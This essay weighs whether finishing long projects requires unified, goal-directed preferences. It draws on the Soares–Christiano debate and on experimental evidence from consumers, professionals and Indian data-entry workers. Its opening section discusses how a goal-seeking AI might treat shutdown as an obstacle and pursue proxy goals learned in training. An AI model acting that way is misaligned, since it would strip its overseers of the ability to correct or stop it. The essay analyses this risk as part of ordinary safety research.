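# Do long projects require unified preferences? The evidence from professionals, firms and AI agents

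## The argument that long projects require wants, and the reply from employees and firms

People and organizations regularly finish projects that last months or years, such as a textbook, a bridge or a clinical trial. The people doing the work often have inconsistent preferences, and many care little whether the project succeeds. Writers on AI safety disagree about what this implies for artificial agents. Some hold that any system able to finish a long project must want some outcome, since nothing else would keep it on course when its plans fail. Others reply that employees in firms who are good at their immediate tasks can finish a project that few of them want for its own sake, when routines, deadlines, checks and supervision structure their work.

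The dispute bears on how dangerous useful AI has to be. A system that pursues an outcome stubbornly may treat an attempt to switch it off as an obstacle to get around. If long projects require such a system, then meeting the demand for AI that can run a company means building hazardous AI. Otherwise, developers might be able to meet that demand without this hazard.

"Project goal" here means the outcome a project is meant to produce, whoever wants it and for whatever reason. "Local competence" is the ability to do the step at hand well, whether or not the worker wants or even understands the project goal. "Structure" means the habits, routines, checklists, deadlines, handoffs, tests, incentives and supervision that guide or correct the steps.

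### Soares's argument

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that the ability to carry out long projects is tied to having wants. Critics had pointed out that large language models could do a great deal while showing little sign of desires, and asked when the people who had expected goal-seeking agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of the day were also poor at long projects, such as novel large-scale engineering or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing, and that this weakness and their apparent lack of desires were "more-or-less the same fact".

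Soares reasons that a long project unfolds in a world too large for anyone to observe in full, and that things go wrong in ways nobody listed beforehand. In another comment, which a participant quoted in the discussion under the essay, he argued that better planning does not remove the problem. A plan written in advance could replace a reasoner who does biological experiments only if it had a branch for every possible result of each experiment, and further branches for whatever each result suggested trying next. Such a plan would soon be too big to write, so somebody has to reason about the results as they come in.

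The reasoner's presence is not enough, because a reasoner that drifted toward some other target after each setback would seldom hit the one it began with. To succeed, an agent must work out what has gone wrong, find a way past it, and turn back toward the same outcome as many times as the project requires. Soares calls this pattern wanting "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that an AI wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. The definition implies nothing about feelings or inner states. He borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might say so of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

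Soares allows that a chess program has a little of this kind of wanting, since it steers the board toward checkmate whatever the opponent plays. One commenter objected that the program does nothing if a person flips the board over, swaps the pieces or declines to carry out its moves. The commenter argued that if chess programs want things, then wanting implies nothing about conduct in the real world, and if they don't, then long-range planning is possible without wanting. Soares can accept that chess programs want things in a narrow way, because his claim is about the range of obstacles a system can cope with. A chess program copes with every obstacle of one type, but whatever completes a two-year project has to cope with many types, such as suppliers going bankrupt, colleagues resigning and customers changing their minds.

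Soares describes the point as almost tautological and offers no measurements. To support it, he points to humans. He thinks evolution produced creatures with wants because returning to a target, such as a good meal, is a large part of how anyone reaches it. The near-tautology makes the argument hard to dispute but limits what it establishes. If "wanting" just means steering back to an outcome despite obstacles, then anything that reliably reaches outcomes despite obstacles wants them. This definition doesn't specify which part of a system does the steering or who can change its direction.

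Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a trained system need not pursue the target its developers trained it for. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, but humans ended up with a bundle of wants (food, warmth, admiring friends) that went along with leaving descendants in the conditions of the time. They later invented birth control, which let them pursue such wants without leaving descendants. Soares expects that an AI that has learned to complete long projects will similarly pursue a tangle of things that correlated with success in training. People who try to shut it down would be one more obstacle to it. *Resources for Chapter 3*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, repeats the behaviorist definition but ties wanting to "sufficiently impressive things" in general rather than to long tasks.

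### The replies: prompts, managers and corporations

Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, disputed the connection in the comments. He pointed out that agents built on language models already turn back toward a target when something blocks them. If someone asks a model how to achieve X given everything that has gone wrong so far, it proposes a method that takes the obstacles into account. If the model is connected to tools that carry out its proposals, the combined system wants X by Soares's definition. But the same model will work toward Y if someone asks it to. Christiano proposed testing whether the system keeps pursuing X after it is asked for Y. Arguments about AI risk need a system that does, because they depend on people being unable to choose what the AI wants or to test for it. He accused Soares of defending a modest claim about behavior and then drawing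 conclusions that follow only from a much bolder one.

Christiano also doubted the example of the novels. A writer, human or machine, can decide what will happen, write it down, and then consult that note while writing each chapter and planting hints. None of these steps looks especially hard. The note is also a small example of structure, because it keeps the ending fixed, so the writer of chapter four only needs to consult it and write that chapter well.

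Another commenter took the same approach to the biologist whose plan would not fit on paper, and suggested asking the model after every surprise which action would now do most to bring about X. Asking many times seemed to this commenter no different in kind from asking once. That is a fair answer to the point about unwritable plans, but someone or something outside the model must still keep asking, keep X the same from one question to the next, and notice when the answers have stopped helping.

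Organizations divide this work among people. One commenter in the thread argued that systems can achieve long-run goals even if the core components doing the work don't want any long-run goal, and that this is common in corporations and also visible in language model agents. The commenter conceded that such arrangements may lose some efficiency. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the comparison most specifically, likening a language model agent to a myopic employee redirected by a manager who "cares about longer term outcomes". The employee thinks about this week's task and does it well. The manager compares the result with the distant goal and sets next week's task.

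Greenblatt argued that in the agents of 2023, the long-range steering did not come from the model, which was the one part nobody understood. People wrote the prompts and the harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory files, tests and instructions, and restarts it across sessions), and they understood why these worked. They could also read the agent's intermediate goals in its chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. He considered this a plausible but not guaranteed way to get long work without dangerous wants, and he accepted that heavy use of reinforcement learning could undo it.

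Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then studying how to keep models' chains of thought honest, answered that Greenblatt had described a system with wants. He said an agent would be very safe if it wanted what its prompt told it to want and people could see that it did, but it would still have wants. He preferred to settle whether long-range ability goes together with wanting before asking whether people can see and control the wants.

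Kokotajlo is right about the use of the word "want". Manager and employee together keep returning to the manager's target, so the pair meets Soares's definition even if the employee alone does not. Another commenter made a similar point about AI, noting that an observer might find no worrying want in the language model alone but might well find one in the model and its harness together. Greenblatt's comparison still matters for engineering, though, because people can read and rewrite instructions that they wrote, but may be able to do neither when the steering is in a network's learned weights. The commenter who raised the harness also warned that, as problems get harder, designers have more reason to let the combined system clear obstacles itself. Enough rounds of that could produce something dangerous without anyone ever training a network that has goals of its own.

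Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, has based a design proposal, the open agency model, on a similar idea. It starts from the observation that large language models are not in themselves agents that seek goals. Drexler rejects the picture of a single agent that holds its own goals, makes plans that people may be unable to read, and carries them out itself, because people would then face one powerful and possibly deceptive opponent.

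In Greenblatt's comparison with employees, the employee is myopic but the manager cares, so the example leaves open whether a long project could succeed if nobody wanted it to. The remark about corporations bears on that question if it refers to firms in which no particular person holds the long-run goal. Whether such firms exist, and whether they finish difficult projects, are empirical questions.

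The participants also tried to turn the dispute into a bet about AI. One gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that blinded raters preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore, and held that AI could do such work without general goal-directedness. One critic objected that the bet defined success at writing but didn't define the point in dispute, whether the successful system would still be as much of a tool as GPT-4. Another thought that a usable measure of being "tool-like" would require many more scientific insights. Employees and firms are easier to study in this respect, because researchers can ask workers what they want, change their pay or deadlines, and observe how the work changes.

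### Coherent and unified preferences

Wanting one outcome is different from having consistent preferences over all outcomes, and much of the older argument about advanced AI concerned consistency. An agent has coherent preferences if they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard version, which has four axioms about options that may involve chance:

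- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y still prefers X when both options carry the same chance of ending in Z instead.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z with a high enough chance of X beats Y, and another with a low enough chance of X loses to Y.

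Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if one can assign a number u(x), called a utility, to every outcome x so that the agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, p₂ is the probability of x₂, and so on.

Unified preferences are a stronger condition. They require one coherent set of preferences to govern everything an agent does, across tasks and over time. An investor who always chooses consistently among bonds but not among holidays has coherent preferences about bonds, but she does not have unified preferences.

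The usual argument for coherence relies on the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with inconsistent preferences worse off, even though each trade is acceptable to it. Suppose an office worker prefers room A to room B, room B to room C, and room C to room A, each time strongly enough to pay $5 for the better room. She starts with room A and $100. A colleague offers her room C for room A and $5, and she accepts because she prefers C to A. For the same reason, she then trades room C and $5 for room B, and room B and $5 for room A. She is back in room A with $85, and her preferences give her no reason to refuse another round, so after six rounds she has room A and $10.

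Many writers on AI generalized from examples like this. They argued that incoherent agents lose by their own standards, that highly capable agents avoid such losses, and that highly capable agents will therefore come close to maximizing expected utility. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this conclusion is empty because any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that only twitches maximizes a utility function that assigns the highest value to that exact series of twitches.

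Katja Grace, writing for the research group AI Impacts, replied that Shah had shown only what is possible, while the question is what becomes more likely. She also argued that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences, which an observer cannot simply infer from its behavior. She gave the example of two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is content to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The two cars look the same from the street, but the second will probably drive off once the partners settle their conflict, and the first will probably stay. An agent with conflicting preferences is under a similar pressure to change.

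In Grace's account, the pressure can come from the people who build and use the agent, from the agent itself if it notices its losses and corrects itself, or from competition, which favours agents that consistently value the resources they need to survive. In her example of pressure from a user, an AI assistant values red balls differently depending on the day of the week. You refuse to buy a red ball for $13, but your assistant buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. You have paid over $2 more than the ball was worth to you, so you have a reason to repair or replace the assistant.

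Grace does not claim to know how strong these forces are. Humans have lived under them for hundreds of thousands of years and remain incoherent. As evidence she cites the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate independence. Her position therefore supports the claim that agents tend to become more coherent, but not a claim about how far they will go. That depends partly on how much they lose by being incoherent, which experiments on people can help to measure.

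The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenges an earlier step in the argument. AI safety writers had often cited "coherence theorems", meaning proofs that any agent that cannot be represented as an expected utility maximizer is liable to choose a strategy that is worse for it in some respect and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes when a utility function can represent an agent's preferences, but it does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns both choices and losses, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. The remaining support is the money pump argument, whose premises are debatable.

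Thornley directs his main criticism at completeness. A person might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar were added to the egg. This is a gap in her preferences rather than indifference, because the extra dollar would make an indifferent person prefer the egg. If she starts with the egg and a dollar, she may swap both for the album, since she does not prefer what she has. She may then swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves her a dollar worse off than when she started.

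But her preferences never forced her to make either swap. She can protect herself by following a rule of never choosing something worse than an option she has already turned down. The rule forbids the second swap, and following it doesn't go against her preferences, because she does not prefer the egg to the album. Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from later choices to earlier ones. He adds that the most careful money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness, so doubts about completeness extend to those axioms too.

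Thornley's rule would stop the office worker at the second trade, because she considers room B with $90 worse than the room A with $100 that she gave up. But to stop there she must refuse a room she prefers to the one she is in, which the owner of the egg never has to do, so the rule does not solve her problem. Thornley has shown that one important type of incoherence need not lead to losses, but circular preferences remain as exposed as before. His remedy also adds a small amount of structure, since the agent keeps its incomplete preferences but avoids the loss by following a rule about its own past choices.

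### Three claims that need separate evidence

Soares's argument is about steering toward a target and does not need any of the axioms. An agent can steer toward one target for two years while its other preferences are circular. A participant in the discussion similarly said that a person can decide to pursue almost any goal for almost any length of time without devoting a whole life to a single objective. Another compared many human wants to an apple pie business that forms while pies are profitable and dissolves when they are not, without ever fighting to preserve itself. In a December 2024 review, Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, accepted that being good at long autonomous projects and appearing to want things are the same observation, which investors welcome and people worried about risk find alarming. But he denied that disaster follows. He argued that an AI might, as people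 do, want both to bring about a distant outcome and to act with integrity, with the second want strong enough to prevail when the two conflict.

Stories about inconsistent people who finish long projects therefore do not refute Soares. A novelist with circular preferences about food, money and company may still work on her manuscript every morning for three years. Arguments that cite employees and firms tend to conflate three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

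One claim in the reply from employees is that workers can complete long projects without coherent preferences. The evidence is that some people make inconsistent choices in experiments, or plan to start early and then put the work off, but still deliver. This counts against the idea that competent agents must be expected utility maximizers, but Soares could accept it without giving up any of his argument.

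A second claim is that a worker need not want the project's goal. Evidence for this must come from people who do their part for pay, from habit or because a supervisor is watching, and must cover what happens when the project goes off course. A clerk who enters data correctly shows competence at that task, but somebody must still notice that the clerk has the wrong forms. If that person is always a manager who cares about the result, the project still depends on someone who wants its goal.

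The remaining claim is that an organization as a whole need not have one preference ordering over outcomes. Departments may rank the same options differently, and the firm's decisions may depend on which department prevails at the time. Yet a firm with no consistent ranking can still contain a founder, a project lead or a paying customer who corrects a particular project whenever it strays from its goal. Disagreement among departments is therefore evidence against unified preferences in firms, but not by itself evidence against Soares's argument. Evidence against his argument would be a long project that met real surprises and reached its goal with nobody, at any level, steering it there.

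## How inconsistent people's preferences are, and what it costs them

The reply based on employees and firms assumes that capable people have incoherent preferences. Economists and psychologists have tested this assumption, mostly on volunteers and shoppers and seldom on people at work. They have measured how far people's choices depart from any single ranking of the options and how much money people lose as a result.

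### How economists test for consistency

Researchers usually test consistency by looking at what people choose under a budget, since what people say they prefer may not match what they do. If a shopper picks one bundle of goods when she could have had another for less, she reveals that she prefers the first. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out cycles among such choices. Once she has revealed that she prefers bundle A to bundle B, directly or through a chain of other choices, she must not buy B when A would have cost less.

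Two choices can violate the axiom. Suppose a woman has 100 tokens to spend on points in a blue account and a red account, and a coin toss will decide which account pays her. At first a blue point costs 1 token and a red point costs 2. She buys 20 blue and 40 red points (bundle A) for 20 + 80 = 100 tokens. She could have bought 40 blue and 20 red points (bundle B) for 40 + 40 = 80, so her choice reveals that she prefers A to B. Then the prices switch, and she buys B for 80 + 20 = 100 tokens, although A would now cost 40 + 40 = 80. This choice reveals that she prefers B to A, and no utility function can rank each bundle above the other.

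A count of violations doesn't distinguish small violations from large ones, so economists often use an efficiency score devised by Sydney Afriat. For a given number e between 0 and 1, A counts as revealed preferred to B only if B cost no more than e times what she spent on A. The score is the largest e at which no contradiction remains, so a perfectly consistent person scores 1. In the example, the rejected bundle cost 80 percent of the budget both times, so the contradiction disappears when e falls to 0.80, which is her score.

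Her two choices also let a trader profit from her. He can buy each bundle for 80 tokens at the prices where it is cheaper and sell it to her for 100 at the prices where she chooses it. He gains 40 of the 200 tokens she spends, or 20 percent. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) analyses the general relationship between how much a trader can extract from a consumer this way and how far she falls short of maximizing her utility.

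Failing the test is evidence against coherent preferences, but passing it doesn't establish that a person has them, because the axiom is weaker than coherence. Afriat proved that choices satisfying the axiom always fit some well-behaved utility function, but that function may be strange. For example, someone who puts every point into the blue account whatever the prices scores a perfect 1. The test also doesn't check whether choices satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

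### Consistency and wealth in Dutch households

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran this kind of experiment online with 1,182 adults from a survey panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts by choosing a position on a line on a graph. The two accounts were equally likely to pay, and the line's slope and distance from the origin varied at random. At the end, the computer picked one round, and the participant received a quarter of a euro for each point earned in it.

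The Dutch participants' average score was 0.881, which means that budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove the contradictions in a person's choices. Only 22.8 percent of participants had no violations. But they were much more consistent as a group than the 25,000 people choosing at random that Choi and colleagues simulated, who averaged 0.659.

A violation can have causes other than conflicting wants. Choi and colleagues' list includes miscalculating a payoff, clicking on the wrong point, and using a rule of thumb because working out the best choice is too much trouble. People may also shift the reference point they use to judge gains and losses. A planner who makes arithmetic mistakes may get the same score as one who can't decide what the plan is for, although they would need different kinds of help.

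Choi and colleagues compared the consistency score of whoever handled a household's finances with the household's wealth, counting savings, property and debts but not pensions. Among households similar in income, education, occupation and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19 percent more wealth. The main estimate in a 2013 working paper with the same title was 18 percent, based on 517 households. That is about €17,000 at the median wealth of €93,000.

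Choi and colleagues then tested whether other factors explained the link between consistency and wealth. They controlled for earlier years' income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness, and how long people expected to live, and the estimate hardly changed. Consistency correlated at only 0.19 with scores on a three-question test of the tendency to reflect before answering, so it did not simply measure cleverness. More consistent people were also more likely to own a home, which brings generous tax benefits in the Netherlands, and this suggests one way that consistent choices could lead to wealth.

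Choi and colleagues chose wealth because it results from many decisions made over years and in different settings. That makes it the closest measure in this research to the outcome of a long project, and its association with consistency is the best evidence here that inconsistency leaves people worse off. But this is a correlation in a fairly small sample, and wealth may instead improve consistency, because people who already have money may get more practice at financial decisions. Even if inconsistency caused the whole difference in wealth, it would have made households poorer without preventing them from buying homes or saving.

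### Small losses at the supermarket and in the laboratory

The losses look smaller in grocery records. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, analysed a panel of households' food purchases and calculated how much money a trader could have extracted from each inconsistency. They found many inconsistencies, but most would have yielded the trader little. Once they allowed for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational. In an earlier version, *Revealed Preference Tests using Supermarket Data* (2010), they concluded that most households were not fully rational but came close.

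These are losses that a hypothetical trader could have caused. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for real cases of this exploitation. Their literature search on money pumps and intransitive preferences found 107 articles, none of which reported anyone continually exploiting a person through circular choices among three or more options.

In a preference reversal, people rank two options one way when choosing between them and the other way when pricing them. In a classic pair of gambles, one offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1. The other offers an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the likely win but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone prices the likely win at $3 and the long shot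 at $5. A trader can sell that person the long shot for $5, swap it for the likely win they prefer, and buy that back for $3. The person ends up with no gamble and $2 less.

Arkes and colleagues found that four of 1,036 articles on such reversals tested whether they cost people money. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that the reversal rate started at 33 percent, halved after three rounds of exploitation and fell below 5 percent after nine. When Chu and Chu allowed at most two trades, reversals fell from 39 before exploitation to 5 afterwards. In a group with no limit, they fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, all but 2 of 54 participants had stopped reversing their preferences after three rounds. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien found that the number of reversals, already low, did not fall, but the average loss from each fell by 39 percent.

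These experiments offer some support to both sides of the argument about coherence. Katja Grace had suggested that agents correct themselves when they notice losses, and most participants did so within a few trades. That so little exploitation was needed supports the view that capable agents will become coherent. A sceptic can reply that years of ordinary life had not removed the participants' reversals. They corrected themselves only when an experimenter arranged the trades and they felt the loss at once. Without such trades, people improve less consistently. In several experiments, reversals became rarer with practice, but in one by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden they were as frequent as before after six rounds played for real money.

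Arkes and colleagues point out that a lack of evidence that incoherence harms people doesn't show that it is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to measure, or may have found none and not published. To check for gaps, the three psychologists asked about 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, sicker or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one worth a closer look. They also cite an experiment by Berg, Eckel and Johnson with more than 800 participants, in which those whose choices were inconsistent over time and violated expected utility theory earned more on average than the others. This is only one experiment, and its finding points in the opposite direction from the Dutch result.

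Some choices that look inconsistent follow a sensible rule. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. Adding an apple reverses his choice between taking one and taking nothing, which violates a standard consistency condition, but he is following a steady rule against taking the last of anything. An observer who sees only his choices can't tell whether he is following a rule or is confused, so measures based on choices alone may count sensible rules as failures.

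### Whether consistency is a stable trait

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested whether consistency is a general ability by comparing how 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China chose in an experiment and when shopping. The customers made 22 choices like those in the Dutch experiment, and the chain supplied 24 months of records of their meat and vegetable purchases. Average consistency scores were almost the same, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 at the supermarket, but customers' scores in one setting were not correlated with their scores in the other.

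Among another 302 customers, consistency scores on three experimental tasks (risk, sharing money and buying food) correlated at 0.25 to 0.41. Supermarket scores from different two-year periods correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills instead of one.

They also compared each person's consistency score with scores from random reshufflings of that person's own spending patterns. In the experiment, 77 percent of people scored clearly higher than the reshuffled versions, but only 23 percent did in the grocery records. Many shoppers' high scores are therefore weak evidence that they were maximizing anything, and the same may be true of some of the apparent consistency in other grocery data.

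The experimental scores are not very reliable either. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) used eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants to estimate how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between people. On their scale, below 0.5 is poor and 0.75 or more is good. When 97 people repeated the task after about five months, the estimate for the efficiency score was 0.51. Comparing two halves of each person's choices in the Dutch experiment gave 0.50.

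Nitsch and colleagues think the scores are unreliable probably because people differ too little, since most participants were highly consistent. The group's average score predicted a person's next score better than that person's own previous score did. Carelessness seems a less likely cause, because letting participants revise some of their choices did not make the scores more reliable.

Unreliable scores do not explain away the Dutch link with wealth, because random error in a measure usually hides a correlation and seldom creates one. They may help to explain why experimental and supermarket scores were not linked in China. If experimental scores have a reliability of about 0.5 and supermarket scores about 0.15, the two scores would have a correlation of only √(0.5 × 0.15), or about 0.27, even if the underlying abilities were perfectly correlated. Chen and colleagues had enough shoppers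 to detect a correlation of that size, so their result is strong evidence against a single general ability, but they could have missed a weak connection.

### Underwriters, judges and other professionals

Professionals, unlike shoppers, train for years and answer for their decisions, but they too can judge the same case differently. *Noise*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes a financial services firm whose customer accidentally sent the same application to two offices. The employees were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but the offices returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

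A noise audit measures how much professionals disagree about the same case. Several of them judge it separately, and the auditor divides the difference between each pair of answers by their average. Two underwriters who priced a policy at $1,450 and $2,550 would differ by 55 percent, since $1,100 is 55 percent of $2,000. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that 55 percent was the median difference between underwriters in an audit of an insurance company by two people who later co-wrote the book *Noise*. The company's claims adjusters differed by 43 percent on identical claims. When 828 senior executives were asked how much they expected expert judgments to vary, their median guess was 10 percent. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, reports a similar figure for criminal judges. In one set of cases, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly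 chosen judges differed by three and a half years.

The audits measure disagreement in judgment, although people sometimes cite such figures as proof that professionals are incoherent. Two underwriters who disagree may each have coherent preferences and price every policy by a consistent method. They may also want the same thing, a premium that covers the risk, and differ only about how large the risk is. An underwriter's preferences would be inconsistent if, say, she preferred policy A to B, B to C, and C to A while her beliefs about the risks stayed the same.

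Variation in one person's decisions comes closer to showing inconsistent preferences than disagreement between people does. According to the abstract of *Noise* (2016), mood and the weather can change the same person's decisions. But a gloomy underwriter may raise her price because she overestimates the chance of a fire, even though her preferences are the same. To tell a changed estimate from a changed preference, a researcher would have to record her estimate of the risk as well as her price.

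The audits do show inconsistency in the firm. It sells the same protection at different prices depending on which employee handles the file, and a customer who applies twice can take the lower price. The errors don't cancel out, because the firm loses business when it charges too much and loses money on claims when it charges too little. Yet it keeps issuing policies and settling claims, and its executives may not suspect how large the problem is. This is good evidence that an organization can function with a great deal of inconsistent judgment. It is weaker evidence about long projects, because one badly priced policy doesn't affect the next, whereas a wrong measurement in a bridge's foundations affects everything built on top.

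Consistent beliefs are not necessarily accurate either. In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) surveyed economists about a screening test for prostate cancer. Those whose answers about the test obeyed the rules of probability were, if anything, less accurate about the risk of the disease. A project manager whose beliefs about a site are perfectly consistent but wrong may do worse than one whose estimates are slightly inconsistent but roughly right.

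A study that scored the consistency of engineers, nurses or managers and then tracked their job performance would settle whether inconsistency makes employees worse at their jobs, but such studies are scarce. Chen and colleagues' review of research using consistency scores lists links with education, occupation, expensive borrowing, income and wealth, but none with job performance. Research on decision-making competence, which uses broader sets of judgment problems, offers only indirect evidence. Arkes and colleagues mention a 2005 study by Parker and Fischhoff in which people who did badly on such problems also took more harmful risks, but it did not connect incoherence in an area of life with worse results in that same area. Nitsch and colleagues found consistency scores unreliable, which would be a problem for an employer who wanted to use them to select staff.

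### Becoming capable and becoming coherent

Some writers on AI draw a more general argument from everyday life. People who want to become more capable tend to earn money, study, and befriend influential people. People who want to sort out their conflicting desires do other things, such as taking a long holiday to think about what they have wanted over the years, or trying unfamiliar ways of living. Becoming capable mostly means learning about the world, whereas becoming coherent mostly means learning about and changing oneself. The two compete for time, and some people spend their lives pursuing inner harmony and finish little else.

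Checking a person's desires for consistency could be a large job. Arkes and colleagues did the calculation for beliefs. Checking n beliefs against one another in pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which for 1,000 beliefs is 499,500, more than anyone could make while also running a building site.

Critics reply that this standard of coherence is too strict. They consider a person coherent enough if she avoids actions that leave her with less of everything she wants, and they think effective people mostly manage this when pursuing a well-defined goal such as making money. The Dutch data give this view some support, since educated and wealthier people were more consistent. We would expect the opposite if more able people tended to be much less coherent.

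The experiments also suggest that practice can make people more consistent at a particular task, even if they don't reflect on what they want. Participants who lost money on preference reversals stopped making them after a few trades, and participants in one of the experiments by Nitsch and colleagues chose more consistently the second time they did the task. A buyer on a construction project might likewise learn to rank suppliers consistently without acquiring unified preferences, because suppliers would take advantage of her if her rankings were inconsistent.

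Another reply, close to Soares's argument, is that the process as a whole must keep working toward its goal, whatever happens in the minds that take part. One defender of the argument from everyday life accepted this but denied that the minds themselves must therefore become more coherent. A schedule or a supervisor could provide the consistency instead. The experiments on budgets and gambles can't test that possibility, because their participants chose alone and nobody was responsible for keeping their choices consistent.

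## Data-entry workers and students: pay, deadlines and habits

Employers decide when to pay workers, what happens if they fall behind, and who checks their work. If such arrangements can make up for inconsistent preferences, they should help people who plan in the evening to work hard but slack off the next afternoon. Economists have tested this on data-entry workers in India, where a penalty and an approaching payday both raised output, and on students, for whom deadlines often had no effect.

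### Present bias

People with present bias give extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now, so they reverse their earlier plans when the time comes. The usual model of this has two parameters. Delta (δ) is an ordinary discount factor, slightly below 1, which shrinks a cost or benefit a little more for each period of delay. Beta (β) is a single further reduction that applies equally to everything that is not happening now. On day t, a person values a series of utilities as

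u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + …)

If β is 1, the passage of time alone never changes the person's ranking of two dates, but if β is below 1, the ranking can flip when the earlier date arrives.

Suppose a worker has a β of 0.5 and a δ so close to 1 that we can ignore it. Writing a report will take her 6 units of effort this Friday, or 8 next Friday, when she will have forgotten some of the details. On Monday both Fridays are in the future, so she halves both amounts, compares 3 with 4, and plans to write the report this Friday. When Friday comes, she counts that day's effort in full and next week's as 4, so she puts the report off. A lateness penalty due next week will reverse her choice if it is equivalent to more than 4 units of effort. With a penalty of 5, for example, she counts delay as 0.5 × (8 + 5) = 6.5, which is more than 6, so she writes the report that day.

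Her preferences on any one day may satisfy all four axioms of expected utility theory, but they change between Monday and Friday. Present bias is therefore stronger evidence against unified preferences than against coherent ones. If she foresees on Monday what she will do on Friday, she has a reason to ask for the penalty herself, even though it can only cost her money.

### Workers who chose a worse contract

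Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, tested whether workers would ask for such a penalty. They ran a 13-month field experiment at a data-entry firm in Mysore, India, where full-time employees typed information from scanned images into fields on a screen. Workers earned 0.03 rupees for each accurate field, plus 15 rupees for turning up, and averaged about 5,300 fields a day. The main results cover 8,423 worker-days from 102 workers, during the eight months when the experimenters varied both contracts and paydays.

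On half of the days, chosen at random, workers could set themselves a target. They earned the usual rate if they reached it and half the rate on everything they had typed that day if they didn't. This contract never paid more than the ordinary one. Leaving aside the flat payment, a worker with a target of 5,000 fields who stopped at 4,900 earned 73.50 rupees, compared with 147 under the ordinary contract. Typing the last 100 fields would therefore have raised her pay by 76.50 rupees instead of 3.

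A worker whose preferences stay the same all day has nothing to gain from this contract. But workers who were present and had the option set a target 36 percent of the time, and only 16 percent of workers never set one. Having the option raised average output by 2 percent, which implies a rise of about 6 percent when workers took it. In a separate test, a one-third increase in the piece rate raised output by 11 percent. At that rate, the firm would have needed to raise the piece rate by 18 percent to increase output by 6 percent.

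Kaur and colleagues also randomly assigned workers a weekly payday on Tuesday, Thursday or Saturday, so that they could separate the effect of an approaching payday from that of the weekend. Output was 8 percent higher at the end of the pay week than at the beginning. If workers discounted the future at a constant rate, that rate would have to be about 4 percent a day to explain the increase, whereas standard estimates are about 5 percent a year.

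Pay can also affect effort by relieving money worries. In *Does Financial Strain Lower Worker Productivity?*, Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues (2019) paid some Indian manufacturing workers earlier than others and found that output rose by 5.3 percent in the days after they received the cash. But that relief would raise output just after payday, when the data-entry workers produced least, so it can't explain their pattern.

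Workers with above-average payday effects were about 14 percentage points more likely than the others to set a target, and the gap grew to about 21 points after two months. The option to set a target also raised their output more than it raised other workers' output, by a difference of about 9 percent of average production. Workers probably didn't choose targets out of confusion, since they averaged 93 percent on a quiz about the contracts and kept choosing targets for months.

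The workers' output climbed through the week, which the beta-delta model doesn't predict. The model discounts all future days by the same β, so pay due tomorrow should motivate a worker hardly more than pay due in five days, and output should jump only on payday. Kaur and colleagues therefore favour a hyperbolic model, in which a reward's effect on motivation grows gradually as the reward gets closer.

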